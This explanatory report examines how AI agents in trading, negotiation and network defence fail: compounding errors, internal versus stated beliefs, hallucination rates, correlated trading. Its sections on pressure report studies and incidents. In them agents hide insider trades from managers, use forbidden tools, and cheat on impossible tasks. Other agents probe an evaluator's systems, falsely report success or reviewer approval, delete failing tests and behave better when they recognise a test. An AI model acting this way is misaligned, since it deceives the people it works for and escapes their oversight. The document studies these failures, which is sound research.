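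The slowest model isn't always the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 took about ten seconds per hand and lost 22.3 big blinds per 100 hands, which is too close to GPT-5.4's result to say which model was better. A firm choosing a model for urgent work should therefore measure the full time from reading the data to acting on it, including any wait for human approval.

Rereading the data just before acting shortens the gap between reading and acting but never eliminates it. An order that depends on the current holding can still go wrong if another program changes the holding just before the order arrives. Software outside the model can handle this better than the model can, for example by rejecting an order to sell shares that the account no longer holds.

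### How small errors add up

One mistake by an agent often leads to others. If an agent records a purchase of 100 shares as 1,000, every later total will be wrong, even if its later arithmetic is correct. Nothing in the record marks the mistaken figure as less reliable than the rest.

Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model looked up certain words and added their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy still fell as it went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models, including the larger ones, made more errors in later turns. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than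 1,000 steps in a single turn.

Long tasks require very high accuracy even if one mistake doesn't lead to another. If each step has the same chance a of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is aⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

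An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets it go about ten times as far with the same chance of success. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make a large difference to a long task, and an agent that did well in a ten-minute trial may fail in a week of unattended work.

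The formula overstates the risk of failure when an agent can notice and correct its errors. If the agent catches nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, 99% accuracy per step effectively becomes 99.9%. But the check has to use new evidence, which the self-reviews in the alert-triage experiment mostly did not.

The formula also counts any error as a failure, even if the record is correct again by the end. In poker, a misread hand does not affect the next one, because each hand starts with new cards. A trading agent can similarly limit how long an error lasts by replacing its own running total with the broker's figure every ten steps. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance that its record is right would then never fall below about 90%, compared with 37% after 100 steps without a correction. This works only if the broker's figure is correct, and it can't undo a trade the agent has already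 made on a wrong total.

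## Why do agents act confidently on false beliefs?

A trading agent can correct its record of its holdings by asking the broker, but no agent can look up an opponent's cards, a supplier's lowest price or an intruder's next move, so it has to infer them from evidence. If it infers wrongly and acts without checking the inference, it is acting on a confident false belief. To an outside observer, two other faults look the same.

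Suppose a nightly backup triggers the alert on the server from the first section. The logs justify only a 3% chance of an intruder, well below the 10% threshold for isolating the server, but the server still ends up offline. This could happen in three ways:

| Fault | Estimate inside the model | Estimate it reports | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief is wrong | 40% | 40% | The agent isolates the server because it misread the logs |
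| The stated confidence is wrong | 3% | 40% | An analyst trusts the report and approves the isolation |
| The action doesn't follow from the belief | 3% | 3% | The agent isolates the server anyway |

Each fault needs a different remedy. Software that compares the reported estimate with the threshold would stop only the third. Better evidence might correct the first but not the third. Telling the first two apart requires finding out the model's internal estimate.

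### Reading a belief inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this for three open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and its opponent each choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and past moves, but not the opponent's strategy.
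- In a simplified poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet on who has the highest.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word and each player gives a one-word clue. The fourth player, the chameleon, tries to blend in without knowing the word.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe estimates a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from a weighted sum of these numbers:

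estimate = W × h + b

Here h is the list of numbers, and W and b are weights that the researchers fit using games whose hidden facts they know. Sobotka and colleagues recorded h just before the model chose its move, then tested each probe on new games. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They also asked the model for the same fact in words, and its answer is its stated belief.

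The internal beliefs were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

This comparison favours the probes, which learned from hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models had no such practice. A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. The check for this was an equally simple predictor given the raw facts of the game. It nearly matched the probe at estimating how often an opponent played each letter, which is close to simple counting. But it did no better than chance at telling which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did much better, so the model must have done some of that inference itself.

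An agent's stated probability is therefore an imperfect guide to the information it has. Firms that use closed models can't fit a probe, so they usually have only the stated probability.

The models' beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. When the prompt described two possible strategies, the larger models' beliefs about the opponent's type were correct more than 75% of the time. When each type played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. A supplier that bargains differently at the end of each quarter would pose a similar problem.

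### Under-reacting to new evidence

An agent also has to revise its belief as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. For two possible types of opponent, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if type 2) / (chance of the evidence if type 1)

One of the prompts in the study describes a type 1 opponent that plays A 28% of the time and a type 2 opponent that plays A 63% of the time. Each A therefore multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25. Suppose the early rounds have left an agent with a 20% belief in type 2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the opponent then plays A five times in a row. The table compares correct updating with an agent that shifts the logarithm of the odds by only half as much as it should:

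| A's in a row | Correct belief in type 2 | Belief of the under-reacting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 27% |
| 2 | 56% | 36% |
| 3 | 74% | 46% |
| 4 | 86% | 56% |
| 5 | 94% | 65% |

Suppose the agent wins a point whenever its letter differs from the opponent's. It should play A against type 1 and B against type 2, and switch to B once its belief in type 2 passes 63%. With correct updating, it would switch after the opponent plays three A's. The under-reacting agent switches after five, although its belief moves in the right direction every time.

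In the matrix games, Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In those two games, "correct" meant consistent with the model's own predictions of how a player would act, so the measure could miss beliefs that were consistent but wrong.

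The models also represented some events more clearly than others. In round 15 of the matrix games, a probe learned to decode the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activity much faster than the moves in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test such an opponent, and a move that is easier to decode doesn't necessarily influence the model's choice more.

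### Failing to act on a belief

For each matrix game, the researchers also calculated which letter would earn the most if the model's internal belief were right. Playing that letter would have improved the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games.

That figure counts gains of any size, even the slight gain a model would make by always choosing the best letter instead of choosing it with 97% probability. The average payoffs measure how much the models lost. If random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34, and acting optimally on its internal belief would have raised its score to about 97. Acting optimally on the models' stated beliefs would also have scored higher than their actual play.

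Part of the problem was that Llama favored the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best choice, but when B was best, B's probability was lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when B was listed first. A firm can check for this preference by relabeling an agent's options and seeing whether its choices change.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the link between belief and action by altering the models' internal activity to push a belief towards a chosen value. This moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of matrix games, where chance would give 50%. In poker, the method did no better than chance for gpt-oss 20B. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. So an agent can still choose badly with the right probability in its prompt, which is another reason to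 let software apply the action threshold when the gains and losses are known.

One result complicates this account. In a version of the matrix games where the prompt gave only payoffs, Llama had to work out each type's strategy from them, and it chose the best action 94% of the time. Yet its belief about the opponent's type was hardest to detect with probes in this version. Llama may have chosen directly from the payoffs and past moves, without forming a clear belief about the type.

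### Do stronger models have the same gaps?

All three models have fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their opponents in the matrix games never adapted. The games were also much simpler than a contract negotiation, although the main patterns stayed the same when the matrix games were presented as a chief executive's business decisions.

Sobotka and colleagues ran some of the tests on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because these models are closed, they could measure only stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, were much more accurate in almost all the tests and showed little of the preference for particular letters. Their updating still got worse over time, but more slowly.

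The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning. Acting optimally on its stated beliefs would have improved its results in only 8.5% of games with two options, but in 28.1% of games with three. The 95% result therefore doesn't carry over to stronger models, though adding one option brought back part of the gap. All three closed models now have successors, which may do better.

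### When a wrong first impression sticks

Written reasoning can help a model act on its belief, which is harmful if the belief is wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies how this happens in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

The model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model could see the last ten rounds but wasn't told which of five fixed strategies its opponent was using. The researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent and whether it would cooperate or defect.

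| Opponent's strategy | Correctly identified, before → after reasoning | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the model's last move) | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

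Reasoning led to better moves against every opponent except tit-for-tat. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, but the model often mistook it for an opponent that always defects. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had correctly identified the opponent earlier in its reasoning.

The mistake became more common as the games went on. The model's average belief that it faced tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. The model also expressed less confusion over time, whether or not its belief was right.

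The model's own moves helped to confirm its mistake. Once it defected, tit-for-tat defected in return. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record looked the same as a game against an opponent that always defects, so the model's conclusion was reasonable given that record. Cooperating once would have tested that conclusion, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round. The model would lose one point by trying this against an opponent that always defects, while restoring cooperation with tit-for-tat would raise its payoff from 1 point a round to 3. A negotiating agent that wrongly treats a supplier as hostile can confirm its mistake in the same way if the supplier responds in kind.

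A wrong belief about the opponent matters only when correcting it would change the decision. The model rarely recognised the random opponent but usually made the best move, because defecting is best against random play anyway.

The written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used another tool to list the 20 words that the model's internal activity most favoured at each point in the text. In 74% of rounds, words about being exploited appeared on these lists but never in the written reasoning. This is a loose test, because long reasoning gives such words many chances to appear on the lists. But it suggests that a supervisor who reads only the written reasoning could miss something that influenced the decision.

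The study tested one fairly small model against opponents that don't learn. Its evidence linking belief to action is mostly correlational, and the researchers haven't yet tried to reverse a wrong belief once it has settled.

### How often do models guess?

The simplest confident false belief is an invented fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures these with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as business and the humanities. A model can answer or admit that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

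wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Google's models guessed much less. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives October figures of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

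If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines 16, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. The rate leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct answers.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and says so. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on one version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. The firm therefore also publishes an index that adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, with 67% of answers correct and an index of 43. These figures imply that it got about 24% of questions wrong and gave neither a correct nor a wrong answer to 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore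 roughly 73%.

Developers also use "hallucination rate" for other measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and later that day as 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was 51%. A firm comparing models needs to know what each percentage is a share of.

AA-Omniscience doesn't test calibration directly, because it doesn't record how confident the model is. A model that says it is only 30% sure of its answers could be well calibrated and still have a high rate. The test also covers factual questions, whereas an agent can often look up a fact before acting on it. Its results are most relevant when an agent lacks evidence and must either guess or report the gap. The university's security agent faced that choice when it listed a web address that appeared in none of its sources.

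### Why training encourages guessing

Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and strengthening whatever produced high scores. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing never lowers the score. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such grading encourages models to attempt every question and laboratories to train them to do so.

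A test with no penalty for wrong answers sets the loss L from the first section to zero, so the action threshold L / (G + L) is also zero. At work, a wrong answer may lose nine times as much as a right one gains, which puts the threshold at 90%. A model that has learned to answer however unlikely it is to be right will then act far too often. If a right answer earns one point in training, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer would raise the training threshold to 50%, and a nine-point penalty to 90%.

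Rewards can also affect the confidence a model states. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after further training to make it a useful assistant. This is evidence that later training can damage calibration, though it comes from one old model and doesn't show which reward was responsible.

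Some tests now reward models for declining to answer instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. Guessing would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68%, so it would score higher on a test that measured only accuracy. But its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never declined, and it would earn 6.8 points out of 15. If it declined the other 40 questions, it would earn 11.

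Developers could train a model to admit when it doesn't know the answer to a quiz question without making it cautious in other tasks. An agent that says "I don't know" when asked for the date of an event may still report that it completed an investigation after its search returned nothing, because its training may have rewarded finishing tasks.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

Newer models often guess less, but the improvement isn't steady. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's guessing rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Google's rate fell to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon, then rose to 11%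 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis has changed its questions since 2025, so small differences between older and newer results may mean little.

The differences between developers are larger than most of these changes. Two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, had rates of 11% and 59%. General ability can't explain a gap that wide. The gap probably reflects training choices, which a developer can reverse in the next release. A firm that upgrades its agent shouldn't assume that the new model will admit ignorance as often as the old one.

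Forecasting gives better evidence of calibration because forecasters have to state probabilities. By the summer of 2026, the best bots on Metaculus had nearly caught up with professional forecasters. The site's scoring uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which penalizes false confidence heavily. Giving a 60% chance to something that doesn't happen scores ln 0.4, or −0.9, while giving it 99% scores ln 0.01, or −4.6. Bots that were often confidently wrong could not have come so close to the professionals. But that result came from a team of ten bots, and combining forecasts tends to cancel out individual errors. It therefore shows that a system built from language models can be well calibrated, but doesn't show that each model is.

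Agents are less reliable when they judge their own work over many steps. In the programming study from the first section, they were far too confident, and more recent agents still overestimate their results on average. Unlike a forecaster judging an outside event, an agent reviewing its own work may repeat the mistake that made the work wrong, and it can't account for failures it hasn't noticed.

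A firm can measure how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy by recording the agent's stated probability on the firm's own tasks before each outcome is known. About 50 completed tasks would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the programming study, but checking very high confidence would take several hundred cases at that confidence level. If an agent says it is 99% sure in 300 cases, it should be wrong about 3 times, but it would be wrong about 9 times if it were really right only 97% of the time. If a wrong action loses 99 times what a right one gains, the firm would break even at 99% accuracy and lose money at 97%. The firm would have to repeat the test after changing the model. The record is also less useful if an agent inflates its confidence to win more authority.

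## Does pressure make agents break rules or mislead the people they work for?

An agent that has its facts right can still break a rule or give its principal a false account of what it did. The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trading agent under pressure to improve its results, and a colleague told it about a merger that wasn't yet public. Buying shares on such a tip is illegal insider trading. GPT-4 often bought them anyway and then hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had instructed it to lie.

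Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the probability of GPT-4 making the illegal trade changed substantially depending on whether its instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged such trades, even with the same tip and performance pressure. GPT-4 is now very old, but researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026), for example, adapts it to study deception among several agents.

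### When does an agent hide the reason for a trade?

Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the trade, the models had to answer whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. The true answer was yes. Shkolnikov measured the probability each model gave to each answer, because a model picks its words partly at random and can give a false answer even when it gave the true one a higher probability.

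Both models favoured concealment more when Amy didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Random errors alone wouldn't explain this difference, because they wouldn't depend on whether a false answer could mislead her. The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

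Giving Alpha the goal of maximising quarterly returns also increased concealment. It rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when hiding the tip protected the profit, and by 3 and 4 points even when hiding it would forfeit the profit. A model calculating how to make the most money would have become more honest in the second case. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the models were partly imitating how a profit-driven trader behaves.

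Telling the model to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and leave out the source had the largest effect. It increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving the model only a motive to hide the tip. A firm could accidentally give a milder version of this instruction, for instance by telling its agent to justify every trade to clients with published research. An agent that had another reason for a trade would have to leave that reason out to comply.

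### Pressure from the top of a firm

In a real firm, pressure often reaches a trader through a manager. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated this with a founder, a manager and two traders, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Only the founder's instructions set the level of pressure. At the lowest of five levels, the founder didn't care which trader was ahead. At the highest, the founder threatened to take capital from the trader in last place every round.

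Each round, the traders received private hints about the market that were right 70% of the time. The traders chose whether to share these hints, took positions and reported those positions to the manager, who couldn't check them. In one version, the manager used the reports to divide capital between the traders. In the other, a fixed rule set their budgets based on what they had actually done, so a false report gained them nothing.

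The traders rarely lied. They misreported their position in 4 of 1,200 decisions when the manager controlled the capital, and in 23 of 1,200 when a fixed rule controlled it and a false report was useless, so many of the false reports were probably mistakes. Under the fixed rule, traders withheld 1.7% of useful hints without pressure and 6.1% with it, but stronger pressure had no clear further effect. When the manager controlled the capital, the difference between pressure and no pressure was too small to distinguish from chance.

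The manager's decisions changed more. Once the founder attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the two traders' capital grew from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0. Much of this increase came from one level of pressure. The manager explicitly threatened a trader's capital in only 0.3% of its messages, though this count relied on a list of phrases that could miss other wordings. Someone reading those messages could easily overlook the change, which was obvious from the allocations.

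The manager seldom passed the threats on, so the traders' honesty is weak evidence of how they would act under direct pressure. The study also tested only one model, which is now old.

Pressure can come from training as well as from a prompt. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to bargain for profit, and it became less honest even though it faced no threat or deadline.

### Six kinds of pressure

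*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied direct pressure on a much larger scale, using 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (agents copying themselves or acquiring resources). Each scenario gave the agent a task and two tools, either of which could complete it. One tool was safe; the instructions explicitly prohibited the other and described the harm it would cause.

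The safe tool never worked. Whenever an agent called it correctly, it returned an error message blaming a fault elsewhere in the system. The agent then received a series of up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Each scenario came in six versions, which put pressure on the agent in different ways:

- a deadline
- money at stake
- a shortage of resources
- a threat to the agent's own survival
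- a chance to gain power or autonomy
- messages about whether anyone was evaluating the agent

Every kind of pressure increased the use of forbidden tools, though the kind with the largest effect differed between models. Among the leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall misuse score, at 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Removing deadlines from an agent's prompts therefore isn't enough to make it safe, because a message about money or scarce resources may have the same effect.

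The tools' names also affected the scores. In one scenario, an agent that needed to read logs could use a forbidden tool called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". When the researchers gave such tools harmless names, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode", o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The tools still did the same thing and carried the same warnings, so the model had apparently relied on the alarming names. A security team might well choose the harmless name for a real tool, because it is shorter and describes what the tool is for.

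These scores don't measure how often agents would break rules in ordinary work. A run ended the first time an agent used the forbidden tool, so even a small chance after each message added up. An agent with a 5% chance after each of twelve messages would use the tool in 46% of runs. If the scaffold stopped the agent after three messages, the figure would be 14%.

### Pressure or a dead end?

The safe tool also failed repeatedly as the twelve messages arrived, so an agent under the strongest pressure had usually seen it fail many times. Some of the effect attributed to pressure may have come from the agent having no permitted way to finish the task.

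Other experiments had similar results. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models attempted 24 variations of a sorting task that differed in threats, prohibitions and difficulty. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated to pass the tests, even when the prompt prohibited it, and they often acknowledged being dishonest. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes preliminary tests in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative.

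An agent can also be given an impossible task by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it unsolvable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model taking the test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

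Impossible tasks are common at work. A buyer's agent may have a budget below any price the seller would accept, and a security agent may need logs that no longer exist. If these agents must always produce a deal or a verdict, they have no permitted way to finish. The principal can give them one by accepting "no deal" or "not enough evidence" as a result.

### How often do current agents cheat?

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The figures below come from Gray Swan and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

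| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates held in practice, an agent doing 200 tasks a day would cheat once or twice a day running on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 126 times running on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in the table mean little because the rates are uncertain. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low score can also mean that the testers haven't found the situation in which a model fails, a problem Anthropic acknowledges in its own audits.

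Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so it's hard to know how many resemble trading, negotiation or network defence. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A security agent makes the same kind of mistake if it stops an alert by isolating a server that another department needs. The tracker can help a firm choose a model, but it can't show how much pressure increases rule-breaking or deception because it doesn't compare calm and pressured versions of a task.

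AISI asked models to break into simulated systems within set rules, and every model it examined cheated. It counted any attempt to reach the goal by breaking those rules as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimums because the automated monitor that searched for cheating may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

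AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They often failed to mention the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a firm can't rely on an agent's own account of its behavior and needs a record that the agent can't edit, such as the broker's list of trades.

### Stated deadlines and real ones

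A deadline in a prompt affects a model only as more text, because the model has no sense of time passing. For example, a message that an order must go out within a minute doesn't reduce the time the model has for reasoning. The time pressure in *PropensityBench* came from deadlines stated this way.

A real time limit, unlike a stated deadline, cuts the model's reasoning short. Suppose a model writes 100 words of reasoning a second and the scaffold makes it place an order within two seconds, which leaves it 200 words to decide. If it would normally check the firm's list of banned shares after 500 words, it may buy a banned share without considering the ban. To the firm, this looks the same as a model that considered the ban and ignored it, but the remedies differ. Calmer wording could help with a stated deadline, but with a real limit the firm has to allow more time or let software check the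 list.

Less reasoning makes agents worse at difficult decisions. In the poker benchmark, GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as at its highest reasoning setting. Reasoning can also help models keep to their instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time made many, though not all, attempts to make them misbehave less successful. Those attacks came from outsiders, so the result is only indirect evidence about an agent under pressure from its own principal.

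Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat, either. AISI observed models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in which it cheated, so a supervisor checking its reasoning for warning signs would usually have found none.

### Do tests predict what agents do at work?

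Shkolnikov argues that GPT-4's deception in Scheurer and colleagues' staged scenario doesn't show that the model had a deceptive goal of its own, because they gave it both a role and a goal. His results support this, since both models he tested concealed much more when the prompt supplied the strategy. But a firm that deploys a trading agent also gives it a role and a goal, often to maximise returns. If the agent then hides an illegal trade, the firm faces the same legal trouble whether or not the model was only playing a role.

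A different problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task on which two Claude models were known to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and cover one task, but they suggest that tests could make some of the newest models look more honest than they are.

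It is harder to measure whether a model recognizes a test without being told. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

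Believing that a situation is a test can also make an agent more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Evidence from real work, which nobody staged, avoids most of these problems. The research lab Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and one deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted.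 We can't tell from these sessions whether pressure caused the behaviour, and findings about coding may not carry over to trading or network defence.

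## What happens when many agents react to the same information?

A decision can do damage if thousands of agents make it at the same time, even if each agent read the facts correctly, judged them well and obeyed every rule.

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 of the shares that have dropped to $44, and selling them lowers the price by one cent. If it sells alone, its principal loses almost nothing. But if 1,000 agents read the same worrying report and each sell 1,000 shares, the price falls by $10, to $34. They get about $39 a share on average, or about $5 million less in total than if they had all sold at $44. The price also falls past $39.60, where the exchange closes the position of any agent that bought at $44 with ten times its own money. Those forced sales lower the price further.

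According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that such problems could arise even if every agent does what its designers intended. Agents that move customers' deposits could also speed up withdrawals from a bank and leave less time to respond. Investors can also trade in the same direction without language models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds using borrowed money hold similar positions in several countries' government bonds, and that their selling probably contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields.

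The best-known case involving software is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). US regulators traced it to a program that sold stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. The Bank of England is now exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (Computer Weekly, 2026).

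### Why more agents don't cancel a shared error

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared ones don't. For example, if some agents overvalue a stock and others undervalue it, their average estimate can be close to the truth.

Suppose N agents value the same share. Each agent's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

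σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

Adding agents shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With σ = 1, the variance is:

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.5005 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 agents is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. When each agent's valuation is typically off by $10, the average of 100 is off by about $1 if the errors are independent and about $7 if their correlation is 0.5.

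### Do better models behave more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap, subtracted that part of its behaviour, and measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

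The remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on a general test of ability and whether both models came from the same developer together explained 48% of the variation in how closely pairs matched on one test and 58% on another. The shared part made up about half the variance of a single model's remainder, so the right-hand column of the table is a realistic case for these models.

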